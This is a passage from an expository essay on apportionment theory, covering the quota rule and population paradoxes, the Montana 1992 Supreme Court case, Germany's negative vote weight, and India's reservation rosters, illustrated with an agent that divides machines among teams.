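This proof also shows that an agent could not reliably avoid the paradox by using its memory of last night's division to choose tonight's, instead of applying the same formula afresh. However the agent divides the starting claims, there is a set of claims for the next night for which every division the quota rule allows is a paradox relative to the first division.

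The case of four claimants remained open until August 2026, when Varshney (2026) published *Quota and population monotonicity across house sizes are incompatible*. Varshney used ChatGPT 5.6-Sol in working out the proofs and writing the paper. The proof assumes nothing about larger claimants or about treating claimants alike. It relies on a single consequence of population monotonicity. If two claimants each keep the same claim from one problem to another, one can't lose a unit while the other gains one, whatever happens to the total and to everyone else.

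Start with claims of 1, 1, 1 and 6 and a total of three. The exact shares are ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 2. Claimant 4 gets two units and one of the others gets the third. Suppose it is claimant 1. (If it is claimant 2 or 3, one can renumber the claimants and run the same argument.)

Now take claims of 1, 1, 1 and 9 and a total of eight. Claimant 4 gets six units, and the remaining two go to two of the other three claimants. One of these must be claimant 1. Otherwise claimant 1 would have lost its unit while claimant 2 gained one, with both claims still at 1. So the only open question is whether claimant 2 or claimant 3 gets the other unit. Varshney records the answer as a variable A that is either 0 or 1. Giving the claim of 9 to claimant 3 or claimant 2 instead produces two more such questions:

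| Variable | Claims | If 0, the unit goes to | If 1, the unit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 9 | claimant 2 | claimant 3 |
| B | 1, 1, 9, 1 | claimant 2 | claimant 4 |
| C | 1, 9, 1, 1 | claimant 3 | claimant 4 |

These are like three contests in which claimants 2, 3 and 4 each play the other two once. The rest of the proof shows that each of them must win both of its contests or lose both.

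If claimant 2 loses to claimant 3 but beats claimant 4, the contradiction comes from dividing ten units among claims of 2, 1, 6 and 9. The exact shares are 1.11, 0.56, 3.33 and 5. Rounding down gives 1, 0, 3 and 5, which leaves one unit for claimant 1, 2 or 3.

Claimant 2 cannot have the spare unit. When it lost to claimant 3, the division was 1, 0, 1 and 6. If claimant 2 now received a unit, it would gain one while claimant 4 dropped from six to five, even though their claims are 1 and 9 in both problems.

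But claimant 2 must get the spare unit. Suppose the claims are 2, 1, 6 and 1 and the total is five units, so the exact shares are 1, ½, 3 and ½. Claimants 2 and 4 have the same claims as in their contest, so claimant 2 must win the unit here too, and the division is 1, 1, 3 and 0. Changing the claims to 2, 1, 6 and 9 alters only claimant 4's claim and the total. If claimant 2 did not get the spare unit, it would drop to zero while claimant 1 or claimant 3 gained a unit, even though none of those three claims had changed.

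So if claimant 2 loses to claimant 3, it also loses to claimant 4. Swapping the roles of 3 and 4 gives the converse, so A = B. The same argument gives B = C for claimant 4 and C = 1 − A for claimant 3. Therefore A = 1 − A, which is impossible because A is either 0 or 1. The contradiction also shows up in the number of wins, because three contests produce three wins, but if each claimant has two wins or none, the total must be even.

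Varshney's argument compares thirteen problems and requires the method to divide the same problem the same way every time. Unlike the proof for five claimants, it therefore doesn't cover an agent with a memory.

### Three claimants, and a case that is still open

The quota rule and population monotonicity are compatible when there are three claimants. Webster's method satisfies both, and Balinski and Young state that it is the only divisor method that does. To see why it satisfies the quota rule, suppose it gave one claimant more than its exact share rounded up, and so at least one unit more than its exact share. Rounding to the nearest number adds at most half a unit, so this claimant's quotient must be larger than its exact share. The divisor is then smaller than P/h, so the other two quotients are also larger than their exact shares. Rounding lowers each of those quotients by at most half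 a unit, so the other two claimants together fall short of their exact shares by less than one unit. The three claimants would then hold a total of more than h units, which is impossible. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that no claimant gets less than its exact share rounded down.

With four claimants, rounding three of them up by as much as half a unit each can take more than one unit from the fourth. The claimant with 680 lost 1.02 units this way, because the other three were rounded up from 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67 to one unit each.

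A guaranteed minimum spoils the result for three claimants. Take claims of 2, 294 and 704 and ten units. Webster's method gives 0, 3 and 7. If every claimant must have at least one unit, it gives 1, 3 and 6, and the largest claimant has six on an exact share of 7.04. Wunder and Cutrone (2026), in *Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations*, calculated how often this happens in a model where the smallest claim is negligible beside the other two. Their formula gives about 24% for Webster's method with ten units, falling to about 19% as the total grows. (Their abstract describes the Balinski–Young theorem as a conflict between the quota rule and house monotonicity. This is a slip, since Balinski and Young's own method of 1975 satisfies both.)

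As far as Varshney knows, nobody has settled whether a method can satisfy both conditions with four claimants, a fixed total and no assumption that larger claimants never get fewer units. The proof for four claimants compares totals of 3, 5, 8 and 10. The proof by Gölz and colleagues keeps the total at ten but needs five claimants. The short proof uses four claimants and a fixed total, but it relies on the assumption about larger claimants. A method without that property would sometimes give a smaller team more machines than a larger one, and few designers would want it.

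### How often and how badly

The theorem shows that every method satisfying the quota rule will produce a population paradox for some claims and totals. Varshney points out that it does not show how often such cases arise in practice, or how much harm the paradox does when they do. The theorem also leaves weaker combinations of properties possible. A designer can combine the quota rule with house monotonicity, or allocate the last few units by lottery and require exact shares only on average.

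Balinski and Young concluded that one should give up the quota rule and would lose essentially nothing by doing so. For American states, the evidence supports them. According to the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, Webster's method would have satisfied the quota rule in every apportionment in US history. *Apportionment and rounding schemes* cites computer experiments by Balinski and Young, which it calls vaguely described, in which Webster's method violated the rule about once in 1,600 apportionments, or once in 16,000 years for the House. Hamilton's method, by contrast, produced paradoxes on real census figures in every case above.

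An agent that divides machines every night would make 1,600 divisions in under four and a half years. Headcounts change little from one night to the next, so it would probably go years without a violation and then repeat the same one for weeks. The larger problem is that team sizes may not be distributed like state populations. Suppose a company has 100 machines, one team of 8,000 people and twenty teams of 51. The large team's exact share is 88.69 machines and each small team's is 0.57. Webster's method rounds every small team up to one machine and leaves the large team with 80, nearly nine fewer than its exact share. Hamilton's method gives the large team 89, but then only eleven of the twenty equal-sized small teams get a machine.

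## Montana, 1992: how the measure of error decides who gets the seat

A designer who gives up the quota rule, as Balinski and Young advise, still has to choose among the divisor methods. That choice came before the US Supreme Court in 1992, in *U.S. Department of Commerce v. Montana*. The 1990 census had counted 803,655 people in Montana, and Hill's method, which federal law has prescribed since 1941, cut the state from two seats to one. Dean's method would have let Montana keep both and given Washington eight seats instead of nine, with no change for the other 48 states.

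The Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, puts the ideal district at 572,466 people, the national population divided by 435 seats. Montana's single district was far above that, but two districts would each have been well below it:

| | Hill's method | Dean's method |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for Montana | 1 | 2 |
| Seats for Washington | 9 | 8 |
| People per seat in Montana | 803,655 | 401,828 |
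| People per seat in Washington | 543,105 | 610,993 |
| Gap in people per seat | 260,550 | 209,165 |
| The same gap as a percentage of the smaller number | 48.0% | 52.1% |
| Gap in seats per million people | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The last three rows measure inequality between the two states. Dean's method does better on the first of these, and Hill's does better on the other two.

Montana relied on absolute differences in district size. It added the two states' distances from the ideal district and got 260,550 people under Hill's method and 209,165 under Dean's. These sums equal the gaps in the table because one state is above the ideal and the other below. The federal government relied on relative differences, which divide the gap by the smaller of the two numbers. By that measure, a second seat for Montana would have moved both states further from the ideal, Montana from 40.4% to 42.5% and Washington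 from 5.4% to 6.7%.

### Why the Court left the choice to Congress

A three-judge federal court had sided with Montana, citing earlier cases that required each state to draw congressional districts of equal population. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Stevens pointed out that the two measures never conflict within a state, because moving a boundary can bring every affected district closer to the ideal by both measures. They can conflict between states, where a seat that brings Montana closer to the ideal moves Washington further from it. He wrote that "neither mathematical analysis nor constitutional interpretation provides a conclusive answer" to the question of which measure is better.

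The government had also argued that courts should not review the choice of method. The Court rejected that argument but held that Congress had acted within its powers. Every state must have at least one seat and no district may cross a state line, so districts cannot have equal populations across the country and somebody has to choose a compromise. Congress had chosen one in apparent good faith and kept to it for fifty years. Stevens saw an advantage in applying the formula automatically after each census, since this avoided a partisan fight every ten years.

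Montana's measure adds up the absolute differences from the ideal district size, counting each state once. A footnote in the opinion notes that Washington has many more districts than Montana, so one could argue that a deviation there matters more. If every district counts once instead, the differences add up to 495,438 people under Hill's method and 649,492 under Dean's, which favors Washington. Choosing absolute difference in district size as the measure therefore does not settle the case unless one also specifies whether to count states or districts.

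The same dispute could arise from the instruction "minimise the inequality between teams." An agent that compares people per machine would give the last machine to the team in Montana's position, but one that compares machines per person would leave it with the team in Washington's position. Both agents would have followed the instruction. The two quantities are reciprocals, but taking reciprocals can change which allocation has the smaller gap.

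Balinski and Young (1977) made this point in *Apportionment Schemes and the Quota Method* against the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff, who had written that the objective should be to minimise inequity. They agreed that apportionment is intuitively about this, but said the real problem is to determine what inequity means.

### Huntington's test

In the 1920s, the Harvard mathematician Edward Huntington built on an idea of Joseph Hill's to work out how each measure leads to a method. When one claimant has more units per head than another, his test is to move one unit from the better-off claimant to the worse-off one, which will usually reverse their positions, and measure the inequality again. If it has shrunk, the transfer should go ahead. A division is stable if no transfer between any two claimants would reduce the inequality between them.

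For Webster's method the measure is the gap in units per head. Let i be the better-off claimant, so that aᵢ/pᵢ ≥ aⱼ/pⱼ. Moving a unit from i to j doesn't help if

(aⱼ + 1)/pⱼ − (aᵢ − 1)/pᵢ ≥ aᵢ/pᵢ − aⱼ/pⱼ.

Collecting the terms for each claimant gives (2aⱼ + 1)/pⱼ ≥ (2aᵢ − 1)/pᵢ, which is the same as

pᵢ/(aᵢ − ½) ≥ pⱼ/(aⱼ + ½).

Both sides are numbers from Webster's table. The left side is the number for the last unit that i received, and the right side is the number for the next unit that j would receive. The division is therefore stable exactly when no number left in the table is larger than one already picked. So a stable division always exists, and it is the one Webster's method produces. Webster's method also minimised the squared per-person error in the Alabama case.

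Other measures lead to the other methods in the same way. In this table, which follows Balinski and Young, i is again the better-off claimant:

| Method | Inequality between i and j | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | aᵢ − aⱼ(pᵢ/pⱼ) | units i has beyond what it would get at j's rate |
| Dean | pⱼ/aⱼ − pᵢ/aᵢ | gap in people per unit |
| Hill | (aᵢ/pᵢ)/(aⱼ/pⱼ) − 1 | relative gap, in either people per unit or units per head |
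| Webster | aᵢ/pᵢ − aⱼ/pⱼ | gap in units per head |
| Jefferson | aᵢ(pⱼ/pᵢ) − aⱼ | units j lacks compared with what it would get at i's rate |

With Hill's measure, the condition for stability comes out as

pᵢ/√(aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)) ≥ pⱼ/√(aⱼ(aⱼ + 1)),

which is where the square roots in Hill's thresholds come from.

A method can pass a pairwise test and still produce paradoxes. Birkhoff proposed a test in which no transfer between two claimants may reduce their combined distance from their exact shares, |aᵢ − qᵢ| + |aⱼ − qⱼ|. Balinski and Young showed that only Hamilton's method passes this test, so a designer who adopted it would bring back the Alabama paradox.

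### Measures with no stable division

Some measures don't lead to a method. Moving the terms of the inequality aᵢ/pᵢ > aⱼ/pⱼ from side to side produces 16 versions, and each gives a gap to measure. Huntington found that four of them are unworkable because, for some claims, every division can be improved by a transfer.

One of the four compares the ratio of the two claimants' units with the ratio of their claims, aᵢ/aⱼ − pᵢ/pⱼ. Balinski and Young give an example with claims of 762, 534 and 304 and 16 units. Starting from the division closest to the exact shares, the transfers go like this:

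| Division | Transfer | Inequality before | Inequality after | New division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 3 | first to second | 0.173 | 0.156 | 7, 6, 3 |
| 7, 6, 3 | second to third | 0.243 | 0.231 | 7, 5, 4 |
| 7, 5, 4 | third to first | 0.172 | 0.160 | 8, 5, 3 |

After three improvements the division is back where it began. Each transfer reduces the inequality between the two claimants involved but changes how each of them compares with the third. An agent that kept transferring machines until no transfer helped would never finish, even though its log would list only improvements.

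### Relative differences and the argument about bias

Huntington had a good reason to argue for relative differences. All 16 versions have the same relative difference, aᵢpⱼ/(aⱼpᵢ) − 1, so they all lead to Hill's method, whether one starts from people per seat or seats per person. This removes the ambiguity that divided Montana and Washington, but preferring ratios to differences is itself a choice. Balinski and Young call the argument neat but hold that it comes down to a preference for one test over others.

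A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sided with Huntington in 1929. Its second reason was that Hill's method is the middle one of the five when they are ordered by how much they favour small or large states. Balinski and Young replied that the committee had no absolute standard for what counts as favouring a state, and that there was a middle method only because the number of methods was odd. The reply seems decisive, since which method is in the middle depends on which methods are on the list.

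When Congress chose Hill's method in 1941, it knew that the method would give Arkansas a seat that Webster's would have given to Michigan. Arkansas was Democratic and Michigan leaned Republican. The vote followed party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the bill.

Deciding whether a method is biased requires a standard that doesn't depend on the other methods. Balinski and Young count the smaller of two claimants as favoured if it gets more units per head than the larger. They call a method unbiased if, over all the claims that lead to a given division, it favours the smaller claimant as often as the larger. They proved that Webster's is the only divisor method that meets this standard.

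Hill's method tends to favor smaller claimants because of where it sets its thresholds. It gives two units to any claimant whose quotient is between 1.414 and 2.449. The middle of that range is 1.93, so a typical claimant that receives two units is entitled to about 3.4% less than that. The range for ten units is 9.487 to 10.488, with a middle of 9.99, so a typical claimant that receives ten is entitled to only about 0.1% less. Webster's ranges for two and ten units are 1.5 to 2.5 and 9.5 to 10.5, and their middles are exactly 2 and 10.

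Across the 19 censuses from 1790 to 1970, Balinski and Young found that Hill's method favoured the smaller state in 56.2% of pairs. That figure includes tiny states that get a seat only because the Constitution guarantees one. Young therefore left out every state whose exact share was below half a seat, and compared seats per head in the largest and smallest thirds of the remaining states. Averaged over the same censuses, Hill's method favoured small states by 3.4% and Webster's by 0.3%. *Dividing the House*, a Brookings policy brief, argues that Hill's method violates the principle of one person, one vote and that Congress should bring back Webster's.

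The federal government had to answer this evidence in a parallel case, where Massachusetts sued for Webster's method because the state would have gained a seat under it. The government argued for leaving out every state with an exact share below one, since the guaranteed seat over-represents all of them. The tilt towards small states under Hill's method then falls to 1.8%, while Webster's tilts 0.9% towards large ones. Webster's is still closer to zero on this measure, but Hill's is closer to an even split when one counts pairs of states. The smaller state is favoured in 50.8% of pairs under Hill's method and 47.4% under Webster's.

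Massachusetts objected that the government's cutoff distorted the record. A state whose exact share rises from 0.9 to 1.1 between two censuses, and which gets one seat each time, has been treated fairly on average. Leaving out the first census, when its share was below one, makes the state look underrepresented. The government answered that Alaska and Wyoming had never had an exact share above one. The three judges unanimously upheld Hill's method.

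The evidence favours Webster's method, though for US states the margin is small and depends on the cutoff used. The case is stronger for allocating machines to teams, because the government's cutoff makes sense only because every state is guaranteed a seat, and most organisations don't guarantee every team a machine. Hill's method gives every team a machine, however small the team, before any team gets a second, so it strongly favours small teams if there are many of them.

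Congress has kept Hill's method. After the 2020 census Montana got its second seat back, and its two districts averaged 542,704 people, while Delaware's only district had 990,837. *One Man, One Vote, One Price* (Kóczy and Sziklai, 2026) reports that no division of the 435 seats could have narrowed the gap between the largest and smallest districts.

### Merging and splitting

So far the list of claimants has been fixed, but parties can merge or split before an election, and some methods reward them for it. Balinski and Young (1977), in *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems*, say that a method encourages coalitions if two parties that merge never end up with fewer seats than they had between them. Jefferson's method has this property, while under Adams's method a party never loses seats by splitting. Peters states that each is the only divisor method with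 its property.

Suppose Jefferson's method divides four machines among teams of 58, 23 and 19 people. The four largest numbers in the table are 58, 29, 23 and 19.33, and the next is 19, so the teams get 3, 1 and 0 machines. If the two smaller teams merge into one of 42, the four largest numbers are 58, 42, 29 and 21, so each team gets two machines, and the merged team has one more than the two smaller teams had in total.

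This works because rounding down discards each claimant's fraction of a unit, and two claimants that merge can combine theirs. At the old divisor, the merged claimant gets either as many units as the two had separately or one more. If it gets one more, the divisor has to rise until some claimant loses a unit. Even if the merged claimant loses it, it still has as many units as the two had separately.

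Adams's method rounds every share up, so a claimant that splits can gain from the rounding twice. With four machines to divide between teams of 70 and 30 people, it gives the larger team three and the smaller team one. If the smaller team registers as two teams of 16 and 14, the larger team gets two machines and the others get one each. If it registers as three teams of 11, 10 and 9, all four teams get one machine each, so 30% of the people have 75% of the machines. The three-way split has the same result under Dean's and Hill's methods.

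Kóczy and Sziklai treat the divisor as the price of a unit and each claim as a budget, which helps explain the pattern. Under Jefferson's method, claimants buy as many whole units as they can afford. Webster's method amounts to giving every claimant a credit worth half a unit, and Adams's a credit worth a whole unit. The credit is the same size for everyone, so a claimant that registers twice gets it twice.

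Encouraging parties to merge can be desirable in a parliament. Balinski and Young thought it would usually help political stability, and AMS's *Apportionment* mentions the view that favouring large parties is worth some loss of fairness if governments last longer. Splitting is also harder for parties, which need candidates, campaigns and voters who can tell them apart, than for software that requests machines, which may only need another account.

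Webster's method doesn't solve this problem, even though it favours neither mergers nor splits on average. A claimant that can choose how to split will choose a split that gets it more machines. With 100 machines and teams of 934 and 66 people, Webster's method gives the teams 93 and 7 machines. If the smaller team registers as eleven teams of six, each has a quotient just above one half and gets a machine, which raises the smaller team's total to 11 and cuts the larger team's to 89.

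Under Jefferson's method the same team would start with six machines and lose all of them by splitting this way. This is a strong argument for Jefferson's method if an agent can't check whether several accounts belong to one claimant. But of the five methods it is the least favorable to small teams, so those that register honestly are at a disadvantage.

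## Germany, 2005–2025: more votes, fewer seats

A divisor method never takes a unit from a claimant that has grown and gives it to one that has not. But that guarantee applies only to the step in which the method divides the units. Germany allocates seats in the Bundestag, its federal parliament, in several steps, and for decades a party could end up with fewer seats because more people had voted for it. Germans call this *negatives Stimmgewicht*, or negative vote weight.

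### From votes to seats in 2005

Each German voter has two votes. One is for a candidate in the voter's constituency, where whoever gets the most votes wins. The other is for a party's list of candidates in the voter's state. Germans call these the first and second vote, but "constituency vote" and "party vote" are easier to tell apart.

In 2005 the Bundestag had 598 regular seats and 299 constituencies. Lübbert (2009), in *Negative Stimmgewichte und die Reform des Bundestags-Wahlrechts*, a briefing from the Bundestag's research service, describes how officials filled the seats:

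1. They added up each party's votes across the country and divided the 598 seats among the parties in proportion.
2. They divided each party's seats among its state lists, in proportion to its party votes in each state.
3. In each state, the party's constituency winners took its seats first and candidates from the list filled the rest. If the party had won more constituencies than its list had seats, all the winners took seats anyway and the Bundestag grew.

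The additional seats are known as overhang seats. There were 16 of them in 2005, which brought the Bundestag to 614 members.

Suppose a party gets n seats in step 1, its list in state i gets sᵢ of them in step 2, and it wins wᵢ constituencies there. Its final number of seats is

n + Σ max(wᵢ − sᵢ, 0).

The sum is the party's overhang, and it shrinks when sᵢ rises in a state where the party has overhang seats. Extra party votes in such a state can raise sᵢ by one while n stays the same, and the seat then comes from the party's list in another state. The state with the overhang sends the same people to parliament, because constituency winners already hold all the party's seats there, but the other state sends one fewer. Only a few extra votes don't change the allocation, and a great many also raise n, which makes up for the loss.

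Hans Meyer, a constitutional lawyer in Frankfurt, pointed out in a 1994 publication that the centre-right CDU would have won two more seats in that year's election if it had received 4,000 fewer party votes in Thuringia and 41,000 fewer in Saxony. Pehle (2008), in *Die Bundestagswahlen von 2005 und 2009*, recounts that Meyer put this example to the Federal Constitutional Court in a case about overhang seats. The judges split four to four in 1997, and neither side discussed the example.

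### The delayed vote in Dresden

A candidate for the far-right NPD in one of Dresden's constituencies died shortly before the September 2005 election, so people there voted on 2 October, two weeks after everyone else. By then the results from the other 298 constituencies were public, and anyone could calculate how Dresden's votes would affect the allocation of seats.

The CDU already had three overhang seats in Saxony, Dresden's state, and winning this constituency would give it a fourth. According to Pehle, it would lose a seat if it got more than 41,225 party votes there:

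| | Up to 41,225 party votes | More than 41,225 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats due to the CDU's list in Saxony | 10 | 11 |
| Constituencies won by the CDU in Saxony | 14 | 14 |
| Overhang seats in Saxony | 4 | 3 |
| CDU members from Saxony | 14 | 14 |
| CDU members from other states | no change | one fewer |

Pehle puts the lost seat in North Rhine-Westphalia, while Haug's *Wahlrechtsurteil vom 25. Juli 2012* (2012) puts it in Saarland. The effect on the party as a whole is the same.

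CDU supporters were therefore advised to vote for the party's candidate but give their party vote to another party. The candidate won with 57,931 constituency votes. The party got 38,208 party votes, according to Der Spiegel's *Der Charme des Partykillers* (2008), down from about 50,000 in 2002. (The magazine puts the margin at 3,387 votes, which implies a slightly higher threshold than Pehle's.) Some voters would have split their votes anyway, so the advice probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But if the party had matched its 2002 party vote, it would have lost the seat.

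Nobody can exploit this in an ordinary election, because nobody knows the thresholds until the polls close. An agent that reallocates machines every night creates conditions closer to those in Dresden. If teams can see each other's headcounts before reporting their own, a team can work out that leaving three people out of its count would gain it a machine.

### Two monotone steps that fail together

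Parliament had changed the electoral law in March 2008 to deal with a different problem, the Alabama paradox. The paradox had become a real danger because officials had divided the seats by Hamilton's method since 1987, and overhang seats enlarge the Bundestag after the votes are in. The new law replaced Hamilton's method with Webster's, which the federal returning officer, who runs the elections, had recommended about nine years earlier. The change did not prevent negative vote weight, which, as Lübbert points out, can occur under any method of dividing the seats.

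A small example shows why. Suppose a designer tells an agent to "divide each department's machines between its sites by headcount, and make sure every laboratory has at least one." One department has six machines and two sites. The north site has four laboratories and the south site has two. The agent divides the six machines by Webster's method, then tops up any site that is short from a reserve:

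| | Before | After the north site hires 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount, north and south | 340 and 260 | 380 and 260 |
| Exact shares of six machines | 3.40 and 2.60 | 3.56 and 2.44 |
| Machines by headcount | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Machines after topping up | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Department's total | 7 | 6 |

The agent takes a machine from the department because the department hired people. The same thing happens if departments compete for machines first. When this department competes with one of 400 people for ten machines, it gets six both before and after the hiring.

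Neither step is at fault on its own. Webster's method gives the north site more machines when it grows. Topping up is monotone too, in the sense that if every site enters that step with at least as many machines as before, every site leaves it with at least as many. But the south site enters with two instead of three, so that guarantee doesn't apply. If x is the number of machines the north site gets by headcount, the department's total is

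6 + max(4 − x, 0),

so each machine that the north site earns by headcount, up to the fourth, replaces one it would have received from the reserve.

Testing the two steps separately would not reveal the problem. Testing the whole procedure could also miss it if the test used population monotonicity as defined at the start, because that condition only rules out certain transfers between claimants. Here, the machine that the south site loses goes back to the reserve, so no other claimant gains it. In the Dresden case, no other party would have gained the CDU's lost seat, and the Bundestag would have had one fewer member.

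The simple test that Balinski and Young set aside works here. The tester raises one claim, leaves the others unchanged and checks that the claimant doesn't lose a unit. If the total were fixed, population monotonicity would cover this case, since any unit one claimant loses has to go to another. If a later step can change the total, the tester needs to check both conditions. The tester has to check them for the department as well as its sites, because the north site, the only one that grew, kept all its machines.

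### The judgment of 3 July 2008

Wilko Zicht, a mobile-phone technician from Bremen whose hobby was electoral law, challenged the 2005 election with a fellow campaigner. Meyer supported them. The Federal Constitutional Court (2008) summarised its decision in an English press release, *Provisions of the Federal Electoral Act*.

The Court's main argument was that equality of votes requires that a vote be able to help the party it was cast for. A system in which a party can lose seats by attracting votes "leads to arbitrary results" and makes competition for votes look paradoxical. The judges accepted that some votes have no effect, as happens to votes for losing candidates under majority voting, but not that a vote might either help or harm the voter's own cause. They also found that the system violated the principle that elections must be direct, because voters could not tell whether they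 were helping their party's candidates or causing one of them to lose.

Only "imperative reasons" could have justified this, and the Court did not find any. The rules served the federal character of the system by giving each state list its share, but the judges said that the Bundestag represents the people as a whole and that other rules already took account of the states. They also denied that negative vote weight was an unavoidable result of having two votes, since it depended mainly on how the law offset constituency seats against party seats. In a passage that Pehle quotes, they called it a break in the system that the law pooled a party's state lists nationally to make use of leftover votes but then counted constituency winners against each state list separately.

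According to the Court, this generally affected the result when overhang seats arose. In Hamburg, about 19,500 fewer party votes for the centre-left SPD could have given it one more seat.

The Court nevertheless let the 2005 election stand, because the error affected only a few seats and a new election would have had to use the same unconstitutional law. The judges gave parliament until 30 June 2011 to fix a procedure they described as "virtually indecipherable for voters". The 2009 election therefore took place under the old rules.

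### Repairs and their costs

Lübbert had reviewed the options in 2009. National lists would make step 2 unnecessary, but the law would no longer guarantee each state its proportional share of a party's members. Using Adams's method in step 2 would give more seats to the lists that tend to have overhang. But it would favour small lists and would only make negative vote weight less likely, while the Court had demanded that it be impossible.

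In 2011 parliament separated the state lists. Each state now received seats according to how many people voted there, and the parties in that state divided them. A party's list in Saxony could no longer take a seat directly from its list in another state, but lower turnout in Saxony could still move a seat elsewhere. Wahlrecht.de's *Beispiele für negatives Stimmgewicht nach dem neuen Wahlgesetz* (2011) recalculated the Dresden vote under the new law, supposing that 5,000 CDU voters had stayed at home. Saxony would have had 33 seats instead of 34, and the CDU's list there would have been entitled to 10 instead of 11. The party would have kept the 14 constituency seats it won in Saxony and gained a seat in another state, raising its national total from 177 to 178.

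Meyer challenged this law too. In a text published by Mehr Demokratie (2012), a group that campaigns for direct democracy, he argued that the governing coalition had let most of its three years go by and had not thought through the consequences of tying seats to turnout. On 25 July 2012 the Court struck the law down, partly because negative vote weight had returned. It also objected to the number of overhang seats. According to the *Joint Opinion on the Amendments to the Federal Election Act*, the judges held that too many of them without compensation would destroy the proportional character of the election.

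The 2013 law based each state's initial number of seats on its population, which turnout cannot change. It then added compensating seats for the other parties until the Bundestag was proportional again. Lübbert had estimated that this would have required 200 to 300 compensating seats in many recent elections and called such an increase definitely unacceptable.

Parliament tried to limit the growth with another law in 2020. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional*, it left up to three overhang seats uncompensated and let officials offset some of the others against the same party's list seats in other states. The 2021 election still produced 34 overhang seats and 104 compensating ones, as Aussiedlerbote's *What You Need to Know About the New Right to Vote* reports. The new parliament had 736 members, 122 more than in 2005.

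Compensation also makes it harder to say whether negative vote weight has been eliminated. Lübbert notes that a party could still get more seats by winning fewer votes, because a larger overhang enlarges the whole chamber, though ideally its share of the seats would not rise. In a parliament, the share matters because members vote against each other, so this is arguably a real repair. But the number matters to a team that needs eight machines to run a job, even if every other team has lost machines too.

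The 2023 law fixed the Bundestag at 630 seats and abolished both overhang and compensating seats. Step 1 now determines a party's total, and no later step can change it, so only n remains in the formula above. Since Webster's method produces n, a party can no longer lose a seat by gaining party votes while the other parties' votes stay the same.

A party's candidate can now win a constituency and still not get a seat. Die Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal returning officer, explains that if a party wins more constituencies in a state than the number of seats its votes there entitle it to, the winners with the lowest percentages go without. Die Bundeswahlleiterin's *Übersicht der Wahlkreise* (2025) lists 23 such winners in the February 2025 election, based on the provisional result: 15 from the CDU, four from the far-right AfD, three from the CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) and one from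 the SPD.

Most of them could have taken seats under a method that Meyer first proposed in the 1970s. It subtracts a party's constituency winners from its national seat total, then divides the remaining seats among its state lists, so a surplus in one state reduces the party's list seats in others. Nationalatlas (2025) reports that 128 of the CDU's 164 seats went to constituency winners. The other 36 went to list candidates, so the party could have seated all 15 of its winners who were left without seats by giving up 15 list seats in other states. CDU voters in those states would then have had fewer members than their votes earned.

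The CSU had no such option because it stands only in Bavaria and all its seats had already gone to constituency winners. Seating the other three winners would have required enlarging the Bundestag or giving the CSU more seats than its share of the vote entitled it to.

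## Hiring rosters in India and search results at LinkedIn: proportion at every length of a list

Germany divides its seats all at once after the votes are in, but many other allocations happen one unit at a time. A university fills posts as they become vacant, and a recruiter reads search results from the top and stops somewhere. Both need an ordered list that is in proportion wherever someone cuts it off. Such a list can never produce the Alabama paradox, because making it longer only adds entries at the end. It is hard to keep the list close to the exact shares at every length.

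### India's rosters

India's central government reserves 15% of its posts for Scheduled Castes (the castes once treated as untouchable), 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes (indigenous communities) and 27% for Other Backward Classes (other disadvantaged castes). Since February 2019 it has reserved another 10% for poorer people outside these groups. The remaining posts are unreserved, so anyone can compete for them.

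Officials turn the percentages into appointments with a roster, a numbered list that marks each post as unreserved or as belonging to one group. The roster of 200 posts in the Department of Personnel & Training's *Reservation for Economically Weaker Sections (EWSs) in direct recruitment in civil posts* (2019) prints each group's running share beside every post. The running share is the group's percentage multiplied by the number of posts so far, which makes it the exact share of a list of that length. A group gets its first post when its running share reaches one, so a group with share p waits until position 1/p, rounded up:

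| Group | Share p | 1/p | First reserved post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Backward Classes | 27% | 3.70 | 4 |
| Scheduled Castes | 15% | 6.67 | 7 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 7.5% | 13.33 | 14 |

These three positions were the same before 2019, as IP India's *Post Based Reservation Roster* for data entry operators shows.

The roster in effect rounds down each reserved group's number of posts and leaves the rest unreserved. The first three posts are all unreserved, although the unreserved share is only 40.5%, or 1.2 posts out of three. This evens out over all 200 posts but makes a large difference in a short list.

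Rounding down can also make two groups due the same post. The Scheduled Castes' percentage is exactly twice the Scheduled Tribes', so whenever the Tribes' running share reaches a whole number, the Castes' does too. This first happens at post 14, where the running shares are 1.05 for the Tribes and 2.10 for the Castes. The Tribes get that post and the Castes get post 15, which delays the Other Backward Classes' fourth post from 15 to 16.

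At post 100, where three groups are due at once, the drafters moved entries earlier instead and put the three at 98, 99 and 100. They call this "squeezing". It prevents delays but requires looking ahead.

### One roster per department or one per university

Suppose a university has 20 departments with six assistant professors each. If every department has its own roster, each one stops at post 6. It has then reserved one post for the Other Backward Classes and none for anyone else. A single roster for all 120 posts gives a very different result:

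| Group | Exact share of 120 posts | 20 department rosters | One university roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Backward Classes | 32.4 | 20 | 32 |
| Scheduled Castes | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 9 | 0 | 9 |

(The Castes' eighteenth post collides with the Tribes' ninth at 120 and slips to 121.)

The percentages are the same in both columns, but the department rosters round 20 times and the university roster rounds once. If department d has h_d posts, a group with share p gets

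Σ ⌊p · h_d⌋ ≤ ⌊p · Σ h_d⌋.

Rounding down in each of the 20 departments discards a fraction of a post, which for the Scheduled Castes is 0.9 of a post per department. An agent told to "reserve 27, 15 and 7.5 per cent of the posts in every department, and never more" would reserve 20 posts across this university instead of about 59.

A fairer way of rounding within departments doesn't solve this. Before 2019, the exact shares of six posts were 1.62 for the Other Backward Classes, 0.90 for the Scheduled Castes, 0.45 for the Scheduled Tribes and 3.03 unreserved. Webster's and Hamilton's methods both round these to 2, 1, 0 and 3. Across 20 such departments, the Other Backward Classes get 40 posts and the Scheduled Tribes get none. Because the departments are all the same size, the rounding errors are the same in each and never cancel.

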